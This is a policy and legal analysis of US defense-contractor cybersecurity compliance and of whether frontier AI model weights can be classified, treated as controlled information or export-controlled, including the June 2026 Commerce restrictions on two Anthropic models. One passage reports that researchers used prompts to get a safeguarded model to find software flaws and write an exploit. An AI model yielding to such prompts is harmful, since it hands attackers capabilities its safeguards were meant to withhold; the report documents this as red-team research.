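The company scores 110 minus 27, or 83. If it required a second proof of identity from administrators and remote users, but not from ordinary staff in the office, it would lose three points for that requirement instead of five and score 85.

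A network can have a respectable-looking score of 83 even if a competent hacker could probably enter it with one stolen password. The score is also a poor measure of protection against a particular threat. A company that failed only the requirement to review logs would score 105, though log review is the control most likely to have exposed Dongfan Chung's downloads.

For years, a company could have a low score without breaking its contract. DoD OIG explains that contractors could comply with SP 800-171 either by meeting its requirements or by having a plan to meet them, and the 2020 rules set no minimum score. A company that honestly reported a score of minus 50 and had a list of planned improvements could keep receiving CUI, because it was complying with a weak rule. CMMC Level 2 is stricter. It requires at least 88 points, allows only minor gaps, and gives the company 180 days to close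 them.

### Who does the scoring

Most scores come from the contractors themselves. According to ITG, a consultancy, the department calls this a Basic assessment and has low confidence in the result because it is self-reported. In a Medium assessment, trained government staff read the company's security plan to see whether it explains how the company meets each requirement. In a High assessment, they also examine evidence and watch the controls work. Only a High assessment would reliably catch a company that describes a login check in its plan but has not switched it on.

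The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), part of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), carries out these government assessments. In a presentation for the center, Spence (2022) explained that it was also assessing the private firms that would inspect contractors under CMMC. DCMA describes DIBCAC as the only body authorized to assess those firms and to assess contractors at CMMC's highest level. Because one center does all of this for an industry of roughly 200,000 companies, most self-assessed scores will go unchecked.

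Contractors' average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, according to a Merrill Research survey reported in Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). The average was above zero for the first time in 2025. But contractors' confidence in the accuracy of their scores fell significantly. CyberSheath commissioned the survey, and because it sells security services to defense contractors, it benefits if they feel unsure.

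An average of 51 is poor even at face value, since a company with that score must be missing at least 13 requirements more than eight years after the deadline for meeting them. Companies have little reason to understate their own security, so the true average is probably lower. MeriTalk also reports that 63 percent of the surveyed contractors that had been through an outside assessment passed on the first attempt. The other 37 percent failed or had to try again, even though companies that volunteered early were presumably among the better prepared and almost all had paid for advice.

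### Claimed and actual scores in False Claims Act cases

The score a contractor claims can be far from its real one. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and the Air Force, gave itself 104 points in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it that the real score was minus 142. According to the Justice Department, the company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

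A few disputed requirements cannot explain the 246-point difference. With a score of minus 142, MORSECORP had lost 252 of the 313 points available. Anyone in the department who looked up the company's record in 2022 would have seen a nearly perfect score.

In September 2025, the research arm of the Georgia Institute of Technology agreed to pay $875,000. The Justice Department alleged that it had filed a score of 98 in December 2020 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist, and that a laboratory doing defense work had no antivirus software on its machines. Georgia Tech had earlier said the government told it that the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions. If so, the case was partly about whether the laboratory held CUI.

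ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which settled for $13 million, allegedly lacked proper security plans. Scores depend on these plans, so a defective plan can make every resulting score unreliable.

Whistleblowers' lawsuits led to all three settlements. The cases show that some contractors claimed to have done far more than they had, but not how common this is, because a false score usually comes to light only when an insider complains or an assessor visits.

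### Contractors' replies

Small companies mostly blame the cost. In the 2019 audit, one company's system administrator said that requiring multifactor authentication caused small businesses financial hardship and that he did not think it was standard for them. He still promised to require it by June 2019. An official at another company thought it unnecessary because the building was already well guarded, though physical security does not stop remote attacks.

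Cost can reasonably explain why a company lacks monitoring systems or hasn't made an expensive move to an approved cloud service, but it is a poor explanation for the most common failing of 2019, since a company can usually set its accounts to lock sooner at almost no cost. Another company in the audit responded by cutting its lockout period from 60 minutes to 30, which was still twice as long as the auditors wanted.

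The complaint about unclear marking has better support, because the auditors found the same problem. DoD OIG reported that contracting offices had not properly marked documents containing CUI or told contractors which category of CUI a contract involved. A company that does not know which of its files are CUI must either protect its whole network or guess. Unclear marking helps explain why some networks had no protection plan, but it does not excuse weak passwords on a network that the company knew held CUI.

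Contractors also complain that there are too few assessors. In its March 2026 report on CMMC, GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Another 14 firms had passed their own security assessment and were waiting for authorization. As an illustration, if a tenth of the industry's 200,000 companies needed an outside assessment every three years, each of the 92 firms would have to complete about 72 a year, or more than one a week. That workload suggests why waiting times became an issue before the requirement started.

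GAO's auditors reviewed plans and interviewed officials but did not test any contractor's network, so their report does not show whether contractors comply. They judged that the department's plans fully addressed six of the seven elements of a good strategy, but not planning for outside factors, such as a shortage of assessors or small firms leaving defense work. Officials said they had not documented these risks because the risks were beyond the department's control, and that they could waive assessments if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers might defeat the program's purpose of verifying compliance.

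The department's own staff were not ready either. Program officials wanted about 113,000 acquisition staff to take an introductory course on CMMC within a year of the program's start in November 2025, but by September 2025, 267 had finished it. These staff decide what security level a contract needs, so contractors have some reason to complain that the government gives them confusing instructions.

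### Inspections of cleared companies

For classified work, DCSA's field staff review each company's security program and give it one of five ratings, from superior to unsatisfactory. The rating reflects how well the company protects classified information and affects how quickly it must correct weaknesses.

DCSA has long struggled to review every facility. In 2018 GAO published *Protecting Classified Information*, a review of the agency, then called the Defense Security Service. GAO found that the agency had simplified its clearance process and improved its checks on foreign influence since 2005, but had been unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016. The agency planned a new approach that would concentrate on the technologies most at risk. GAO criticized it for starting to test this approach before working out who would do what, how many staff it needed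 and how it would cooperate with contractors and other agencies.

Little had changed seven years later. DCSA now oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), and department guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months. DCSA completed the following numbers of reviews, some of them remotely.

| Fiscal year | Security reviews completed |
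|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 |
| 2022 | 2,775 |
| 2023 | 3,618 |
| 2024 | 4,692 |
| 2025 | 4,634 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 are low because the agency relied on remote monitoring during the pandemic. In 2023 it was responsible for reviewing 9,611 facilities and completed about 38 percent of those reviews. Even the 4,634 reviews it completed in 2025 equal only 37 percent of the number of facilities it oversees.

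In 2023 DCSA told its superiors that it had the resources to oversee only 25 to 30 percent of the cleared industry properly. It asked for several hundred more field staff, including 230 inspectors and 164 computer security specialists. The undersecretary's office had not acted on the proposal by September 2025, and its officials told GAO that the request lacked data and was poorly tied to policy requirements. DCSA officials say they find 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for every year that a review is late. DCSA has an interest in a high figure because it is asking for money, but it is plausible that weaknesses increase with delay. Participants in ten of GAO's 12 focus groups with field staff also said that long gaps between reviews raise the risk.

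A separate DCSA center handles about 5,000 cleared facilities that keep no classified material on site. It was supposed to free field staff for more complex facilities, but all 12 focus groups of regional inspectors described it as ineffective, and participants complained that it was understaffed. The groups included 80 people, about a quarter of the regional workforce.

At the end of fiscal year 2025, DCSA had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record, meaning exploitable weaknesses that violated NISP rules. The largest groups concerned security procedures (231), training and briefings (204), and decisions about who may see classified information (162). Only 111 concerned computer system security.

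The agency also recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in the year. These are failures to follow the rules in a way that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. Contractors reported most of them themselves, and by September 2025 the agency had closed 576. Most of the violations were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system.

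Weak security on unclassified networks also endangers classified information, because classified files can spill onto those networks, where they have no more protection than the CUI beside them. In the security incident reported in the 2019 audit, a company let classified information reach its internal network, its webmail and a commercial cloud service. The company found the problem itself, but neither it nor its customer, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, acted promptly. DoD OIG wrote that the information stayed unprotected for almost two years.

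### Whether compliance is worse for unclassified data

The two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. The weaknesses listed in the 2019 audit add up to 46, or about five for each of the nine companies tested. DCSA's 1,032 open vulnerabilities come to about one for every 12 cleared facilities. A direct comparison would make compliance with the CUI rules look about 60 times worse.

The comparison is unsound, however. DCSA's figure includes only weaknesses still open on one day in late September, and 78 percent of those were no more than 90 days old. Companies had already fixed many others, and most of the facilities had not had a recent inspection. DCSA also counts lapses such as a missing training record as vulnerabilities under the NISP, while the inspector general's auditors checked a few controls they considered critical.

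In a better test, the same auditors would visit companies with both kinds of system and check the controls that both regimes require, such as limits on access, login security and reviews of activity logs. The Defense Department had an opportunity to move in this direction in May 2018, when it made DCSA the lead agency for overseeing contractors' CUI as well as their classified information, but by February 2019 DCSA had not begun overseeing the CUI on contractors' networks.

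Without such a test, the evidence supports only a limited judgment. Many contractors have not met the rules for unclassified data, as their own average score confirms. Compliance is probably better for classified data, because DCSA must authorize a classified system before a company can use it, and because inspectors reached thousands of facilities in a year when most holders of CUI assessed themselves. But more than half of cleared facilities had no review in 2025, so nobody knows how many problems inspectors would have found there.

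Audits are an even poorer guide to how often attackers succeed. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors, a tiny share of the defense industry, reported 248 security incidents to the department's Cyber Crime Center. The total includes lost laptops and accidental disclosures as well as break-ins. The low number of companies reporting could mean that few suffered intrusions or that others failed to notice them. Three of the nine contractors tested in 2019 did not properly record or review activity on their systems and might have missed an intrusion. A company that starts reviewing its logs may discover intrusions it had missed for years, so better compliance could at first increase the number of reported thefts.

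## Whether frontier model weights can be classified or treated as controlled government information

DCSA inspects companies that hold classified information, and contractors that hold CUI score themselves against SP 800-171. Neither requirement applies to the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, unless those weights are classified or CUI. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) explains that US developers have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access to them. Whether an official could classify such weights depends more on whether the government has any claim to them than on how dangerous the model is.

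### The government's claim to the file

A frontier model would probably pass most of the tests in Executive Order 13526. The order's subject areas include technological matters relating to national security and the capabilities of systems. If a model can find software flaws that human experts have missed, an official could easily describe the damage a foreign state might do with it. The order covers documentary material in any physical form, so the model's format would not exclude it.

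Frontier model weights are difficult to classify because *Executive Order 13526* (2009) covers only information that the government owns, controls, produced or had produced. In the National Archives' copy, this condition appears both among the four requirements for classification and in the definition of "information". A privately owned file with no government connection therefore falls outside the order, whatever harm its theft might do. No later amendment appears to have changed either passage.

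It is fairly clear when the government owns model weights and when they were produced by or for it. The government could buy a set of weights, train a model in a national laboratory, or pay a company to train one. A company that trains a model for general sale and later sells the Army a subscription has not produced the model for the Army.

Control is vaguer, because the order does not define it. An earlier order, from 1995, defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, which would exclude weights that no agency originated. An official might argue that the word now has a wider meaning that covers any model whose release the government can restrict. The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models for part of June 2026, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. But export law also restricts privately made drawings without turning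 them into government information. If such restrictions counted as control, the condition would exclude very little.

A willing developer could remove the difficulty by signing a contract that gives an agency ownership of the weights or authority over who sees them. Without such a contract, even a willing developer would have trouble getting its weights classified, because the agency would have to apply the same conditions. The order's sanctions also apply only to federal employees and the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so an official could find little in the order to threaten any other company with.

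### Whether weights are CUI

The definition of controlled unclassified information (CUI) excludes a company's own information that neither came from a government agency nor was made for one. A developer's commercial weights fall under this exclusion, even if they are trade secrets and export-controlled.

If an agency received a copy of the weights, for example to test them, that copy would probably be controlled unclassified information (CUI), because federal law restricts what officials may do with a company's trade secrets. The developer's original would keep its existing status, just as the original of a self-funded drawing does after the Army receives a copy. Testing may not require giving the government a copy, since testers can send questions to the model on the developer's servers and receive only its answers.

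Work for the Defense Department could bring the weights closer to being controlled unclassified information (CUI). DFARS 252.204-7012 covers CUI that a contractor uses in support of a contract, and a contracting officer might argue that a model the Army uses to plan convoys contains technical information with a military application. The developer would reply that the same weights have ordinary civilian uses, such as helping students with homework. Even if the government won this argument, the weights would only come under NIST SP 800-171, which lacks some of the measures that NIST recommends against skilled state attackers.

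### Two laws that impose secrecy on private work

At least two federal laws let the government impose secrecy on information that private people produced on their own. The better known is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data, a category Congress created in 1946. It covers all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the Act, whose definition does not require the government to own the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created, even if a physicist works out a bomb design privately at home.

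Courts have barely tested this idea. In 1979 the government invoked the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer held no clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. A district judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived.

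The weights of a general-purpose model do not plainly fit the definition, because very little of what the model can do concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear material. A model that could explain how to design a nuclear weapon is a harder case, because the Energy Department could argue that its weights contain Restricted Data in another form. The developer might respond by training the model further to remove that knowledge. Even if the department won, its claim would rest on the model's nuclear knowledge, so the Act would not cover a model that was equally good at breaking into computers but could not help design a bomb.

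The other law is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. When someone applies for a US patent, the patent office can show the application to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner of patents orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent, even if the government has no property interest in the invention. An order lasts up to a year, but the commissioner can renew it. The owner can claim compensation.

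A developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent. Developers have little reason to patent weights, because a patent requires disclosing the invention, and weights are valuable largely because nobody else has them. Developers do patent some training methods, and a secrecy order could cover a method described in an application, but it would not require the company to protect the resulting weights.

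Congress could write a similar law for weights, but it would face the question that the *Progressive* case left open. It would also face a newer question about whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Vagle considers this unclear, but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections either way.

### Three copies of one model

Suppose a developer trains a model with its own money and sells access to the public. It also installs the same model on a classified Defense Department network and makes a version for an intelligence agency by training the model further on classified reports.

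| | Commercial model | Same model on a classified network | Version trained on classified data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's claim to the file | None | It holds a copy under licence | The developer made this version for it |
| Can an official classify it? | No | Perhaps, but the same numbers are on commercial servers | Yes |
| Is it CUI? | No | Probably, if it stays unclassified | No, once classified |
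| Main protection | The developer's own measures | The rules for the classified network | The same rules, plus limits on who needs to know |
| What a thief would gain | The whole model | The whole model | The whole model, and perhaps some of the classified reports |

The version trained on classified reports is the easiest to classify. Derivative classification under Executive Order 13526 includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Models can memorize passages from their training data and reproduce them when prompted, so this version's weights may contain information from the reports. Staff could mark the weights based on the reports' markings, without a new decision by a senior official. The order, issued in 2009, has no test for whether a trained model still reveals a particular secret, so a cautious agency would probably give all the weights the highest marking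 found in the training data.

Only part of that file comes from classified sources, however. Its weights are the commercial weights plus the adjustments made by training on the reports. Some training methods store these adjustments in a separate, much smaller file. An agency could then classify the smaller file without classifying the commercial weights.

The copy on the classified network is the most likely to mislead people about how secure the model is. Cleared staff run it on an authorized system with no ordinary internet connection, and security officers would normally treat a disk from that system as classified until someone had reviewed it. These precautions protect analysts' questions and documents and guard the model against tampering, but they do not keep the weights secret, because the developer has an identical file on its commercial servers.

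Suppose, using invented figures, that each year a foreign state has a 5 percent chance of stealing the commercial copy of the weights and, independently, a 0.1 percent chance of stealing the copy on the classified network. Its annual chance of stealing at least one copy is 1 − (0.95 × 0.999), or about 5.1 percent. Perfect security on the classified network would lower this only to 5 percent.

Every lawful copy of a Secret drawing is also Secret and subject to the same rules, so this problem does not arise. If an official classified the network copy of the weights on the theory that the government controls it, the government would still have no claim to the original the developer copied.

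Government policy will probably produce more of these well-guarded copies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, allows agencies to use customized versions of commercial AI. It also orders defense and intelligence agencies to start exchanging models across their separate secure networks.

### Section 1513 and the AI that the department buys

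Congress has addressed the security of model weights without relying on classification. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists model weights in the definition of covered technology, along with the source code, training data, training methods and evaluation software behind an acquired system.

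The department must, as far as feasible, build the framework as an extension of its existing programs, including CMMC, and draw on NIST's standards. It must then change its contract rules, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host covered AI for the department have to comply. The most capable systems come first. The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes classified networks and the systems that control weapons. CMMC currently has no comparable requirements, even at its highest level.

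The reach of section 1513 depends partly on what "acquired" means. If the department buys a model that the developer also sells to the public, the original weights are arguably a component involved in developing the purchased system. On that reading, the department could set security requirements for the developer's commercial copy as well as its own. Developers would presumably prefer a narrower reading that covers only the systems serving the department, and they could cite the instruction to tailor requirements narrowly. It is also unclear whether the department "acquires" a model when it only pays to send requests to the developer's servers.

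Even on the broad reading, section 1513 leaves out developers that do not sell to the department, and it leaves out a contractor's newest model until the department acquires it. The second gap leaves a model uncovered when theft would matter most, because a foreign state that stole it before its release would have the most time to use it while it was still among the best.

The law sets no deadline for finishing the framework. The department had to update Congress by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). *CMMC for AI?* also notes that CMMC took years to get from a provision in an earlier defense act into contracts. The department does not appear to have published a framework. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide from a company that sells compliance advice, still described the framework as under development after the June date passed.

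In July, the Department of War (2026) announced the suspension of the second phase of CMMC, the program that the framework is supposed to extend. Its acquisition chief, Michael Duffey, spoke of removing "paralyzing costs" for suppliers. A new layer of AI requirements would go against that policy. Section 1513 also gives the department grounds for restraint, because it requires the department to weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development.

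### Executive Order 14409 and Memorandum 11

President Trump signed two directives on AI in the first week of June 2026. Neither published text classifies commercial model weights or requires private developers to secure them.

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) mainly concerns what models can do to computer networks. It directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days. The order says that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory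 licence.

The order's most specific protection for models is its requirement that this early access come with suitable terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These terms guard against leaks on the government's side but don't protect the developer's own servers. Under the order, the government's assessment of a model's hacking ability may be classified even though the weights that would let someone do the hacking remain unclassified.

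Press accounts are the main source on the framework itself, which agencies had to design within 60 days. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that officials briefed companies privately on August 4 and exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reported that the White House did not plan to release the details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner complained in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

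The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026), relaying an Axios report based on three unnamed sources, adds that the framework is classified and that models under review will be kept in secure environments. If so, the review could create more well-guarded copies of commercial models. But this account is third-hand, and classifying the review process would not make the models themselves classified.

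Memorandum 11 offers developers more. It gives the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until early October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence on threats, stage joint mock attacks, help vet staff and improve data center security. They may also support security research that companies cannot do alone and provide the kind of technical help that defense contractors receive. The memorandum also mentions distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers. Distillation requires no access to the weights, so neither classifying them nor storing them more securely would prevent it.

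Some coverage made the memorandum sound stronger than its published text. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) described it as directing agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare saw a more "custodial" attitude in both directives. But the developers keep custody of the weights and decide whether to accept the help. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by early September. That annex may go further, but outsiders cannot check.

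### What classification would add and what it would cost

If Congress or a contract removed the legal obstacle, classifying model weights would replace voluntary help with the NISP's full duties, including inspections and cleared staff. The threat of foreign espionage is serious enough to make classification attractive. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain the results of American AI research, and listed insiders and advanced cyber espionage among their methods. Memorandum 11 has since replaced that document, but nothing in the newer text suggests the administration thinks the threat has shrunk.

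Classification would also let the government investigate employees in ways that are difficult for a private company. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers and offer a copy of the report. A counterintelligence check is of little use if a possible spy can see the results. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

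The most obvious drawback of classifying the weights is the harm to the commercial service. Customers send requests over the internet to servers that hold the weights, while classified systems normally have no connection to the public internet. Engineers could put a guarded gateway between the two, but letting anonymous customers query a Secret system would defeat much of its purpose. Someone could also make the legal argument that, if the weights were classified, every answer would be classified information "in new form", even a recipe. An official could declare ordinary answers unclassified, but would first need to be confident that customers could not use them to reconstruct anything classified.

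Losing public customers would also remove much of the money that pays for training new models. The government could replace that money at great expense or accept slower progress, but the lead that secrecy protects might not last long enough to justify either. The Straits Times described a wave of open-weight models from Chinese developers that rival leading American products, although such models have typically lagged behind the best. If a rival publishes a model nearly as good within a year, classification protects the lead only for that year.

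Staffing would be the other large burden. The NISP generally limits clearances to US citizens, though noncitizens can in rare cases get limited access. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the noncitizen share is smaller, but even a much smaller share would include people whom a developer could not easily replace. Citizens could not access the weights until they received their clearances.

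A citizenship rule is also a crude test of loyalty. It would have admitted Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung, who were both naturalized citizens with security clearances. According to a report in The Information that Just Security cites, officials nevertheless considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

Requiring clearances would disrupt a developer more if more people needed access to the raw weights. If only a few dozen engineers could move or copy the file, and everyone else worked through monitored tools, a developer might manage with a small cleared team. Research makes this harder, because many staff need to change the weights, inspect them or train new versions.

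Just Security proposes varying the checks by role instead, with basic screening for most employees and the closest scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards. Foreign nationals could pass based on their contacts and conduct. The government could carry out the most sensitive checks under Memorandum 11 and send the company only a recommendation, which might avoid the California problem. The proposal does not require classifying the weights, but it works only at companies that choose to take part.

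## Export control and trade secret law applied to model weights

Export law covered the papers on Chi Mak's disc because they fell within a category on the Munitions List, and Dongfan Chung's six documents were trade secrets. None needed a classification marking to be protected. A developer's private weights almost certainly qualify as trade secrets too, as long as the developer takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Their status under export law has changed several times since January 2025, and the Commerce Department's control list no longer has an entry for them.

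### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule. It dealt mainly with advanced chips, but it also put model weights on the department's control list for the first time, under entry 4E091. The entry covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The rule excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best published one.

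Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence. According to the National Law Review, the department would normally have refused licences for destinations outside a short list of allied countries. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in a facility built around American AI chips.

Some of the rule's exemptions came with security conditions. Companies from the United States and close allies could move weights to many countries without a licence if they met standards for storing them. Operators of foreign data centers could seek advance approval to receive chips by accepting conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and staff. These conditions were unusually specific for export law, which usually leaves security measures to the company. But companies accepted them in return for permission to move weights or chips abroad, so a developer that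 kept every copy of its weights in the United States would have had no new duty to guard them.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But it did not amend the regulations, so 4E091 remained in them for another 18 months. The Government Accountability Office concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. In July the National Law Review was still warning that officials could revive the weights control without new rulemaking.

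That possibility ended on November 19, 2026, when a new rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and states that nobody ever enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the change removes 4E091, the provision on weights trained abroad, and the approval scheme for data centers.

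Export law still applies to model weights. American technology that isn't on the Commerce Control List usually falls into a residual category called EAR99, which presumably now includes closed weights. Companies can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or to certain users, such as foreign weapons programs. A developer could therefore probably send its weights to a partner in Germany without a licence, whereas Mak needed one to send his papers almost anywhere.

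The November rule is meant to limit rivals' computing power instead. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to data centers, in any country, that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under an arms embargo. Since a thief needs suitable chips to run a stolen model, the rule might make stolen weights less useful, but it doesn't make them harder to steal. An earlier rule, from January 2026, did mention weights. According to the National Law Review, it allowed exports of some advanced chips to China if, among other conditions, cloud companies promised not to transfer weights trained on those chips.

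### The letter of June 12, 2026

The department was not enforcing its general control on weights, but it used export law against a particular model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

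Researchers at Amazon then used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

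On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricting exports of two AI models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, quotes the main order, which required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The order included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

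An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military intelligence, which lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It binds the company that receives it, and the department does not have to publish it.

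Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. News Times reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, while iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence users. Both can be right, since he apparently stated the risk that the regulation requires without giving evidence for it. This fits the complaint in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter lacked specific details of the security concern.

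Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available. The law firm HSF Kramer reports on Mondaq that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship data, presumably to be able to comply with such an order without cutting off every user.

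The letter said the order covered "foreign persons", though Anthropic and much of the press described it as covering "foreign nationals". The letter's term is narrower because the EAR do not count permanent residents as foreign persons. A Canadian researcher with a green card could probably have kept using the models lawfully if Anthropic had been able to distinguish her from other users.

### The partial exemption and the withdrawal

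On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted only Mythos 5. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the letter allowed Anthropic to provide the model to more than 100 American institutions listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

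Because the letter did not mention Fable 5, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could, on paper, use the version with fewer safeguards but still needed a licence for the safer one.

The department withdrew the controls on June 30. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick said that exports of either model, including deemed exports, no longer required a licence. Yet the National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. The two accounts are consistent because the remaining limit was Anthropic's choice rather than a legal requirement.

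| Period | Licence requirement | Fable 5 in practice | Mythos 5 in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 26 | Both models, for every foreign person | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 to 30 | Unchanged for Fable 5, partly lifted for Mythos 5 | Off for everyone | Returning to the listed institutions |
| From June 30 | None under the June letters | Public worldwide from July 1 | A set of US organizations, with talks about adding more |

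Mythos 5 had never been open to the public, so restoring access for a small group was similar to its original release. Anthropic said in its post that it was still coordinating with the government on giving access to more American and foreign partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after its legal order ended.

*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

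No second letter of this kind to an AI developer appears to have become public, but others may exist, since these letters are private. The National Law Review notes that when the department used one in April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's sales of a chip to China, the only public record was Nvidia's filing to investors. The nearest parallel involving an AI developer came on June 26, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners, but it did so at the government's request and not under an export order.

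### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The June order had an uncertain legal basis, mainly because Anthropic's customers receive its models' answers, such as a corrected spreadsheet, but never the weights. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export law has long covered intangible things such as source code, but the law was written for transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another.

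Mayer Brown's lawyers give several reasons for doubt. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and that advice was still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think it lacks that power now. The law also defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The military intelligence regulation covers particular countries, but the letter applied worldwide.

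In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including freely downloadable ones, had the same capabilities. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. The department has since withdrawn the order, so the court may never need to rule on these arguments.

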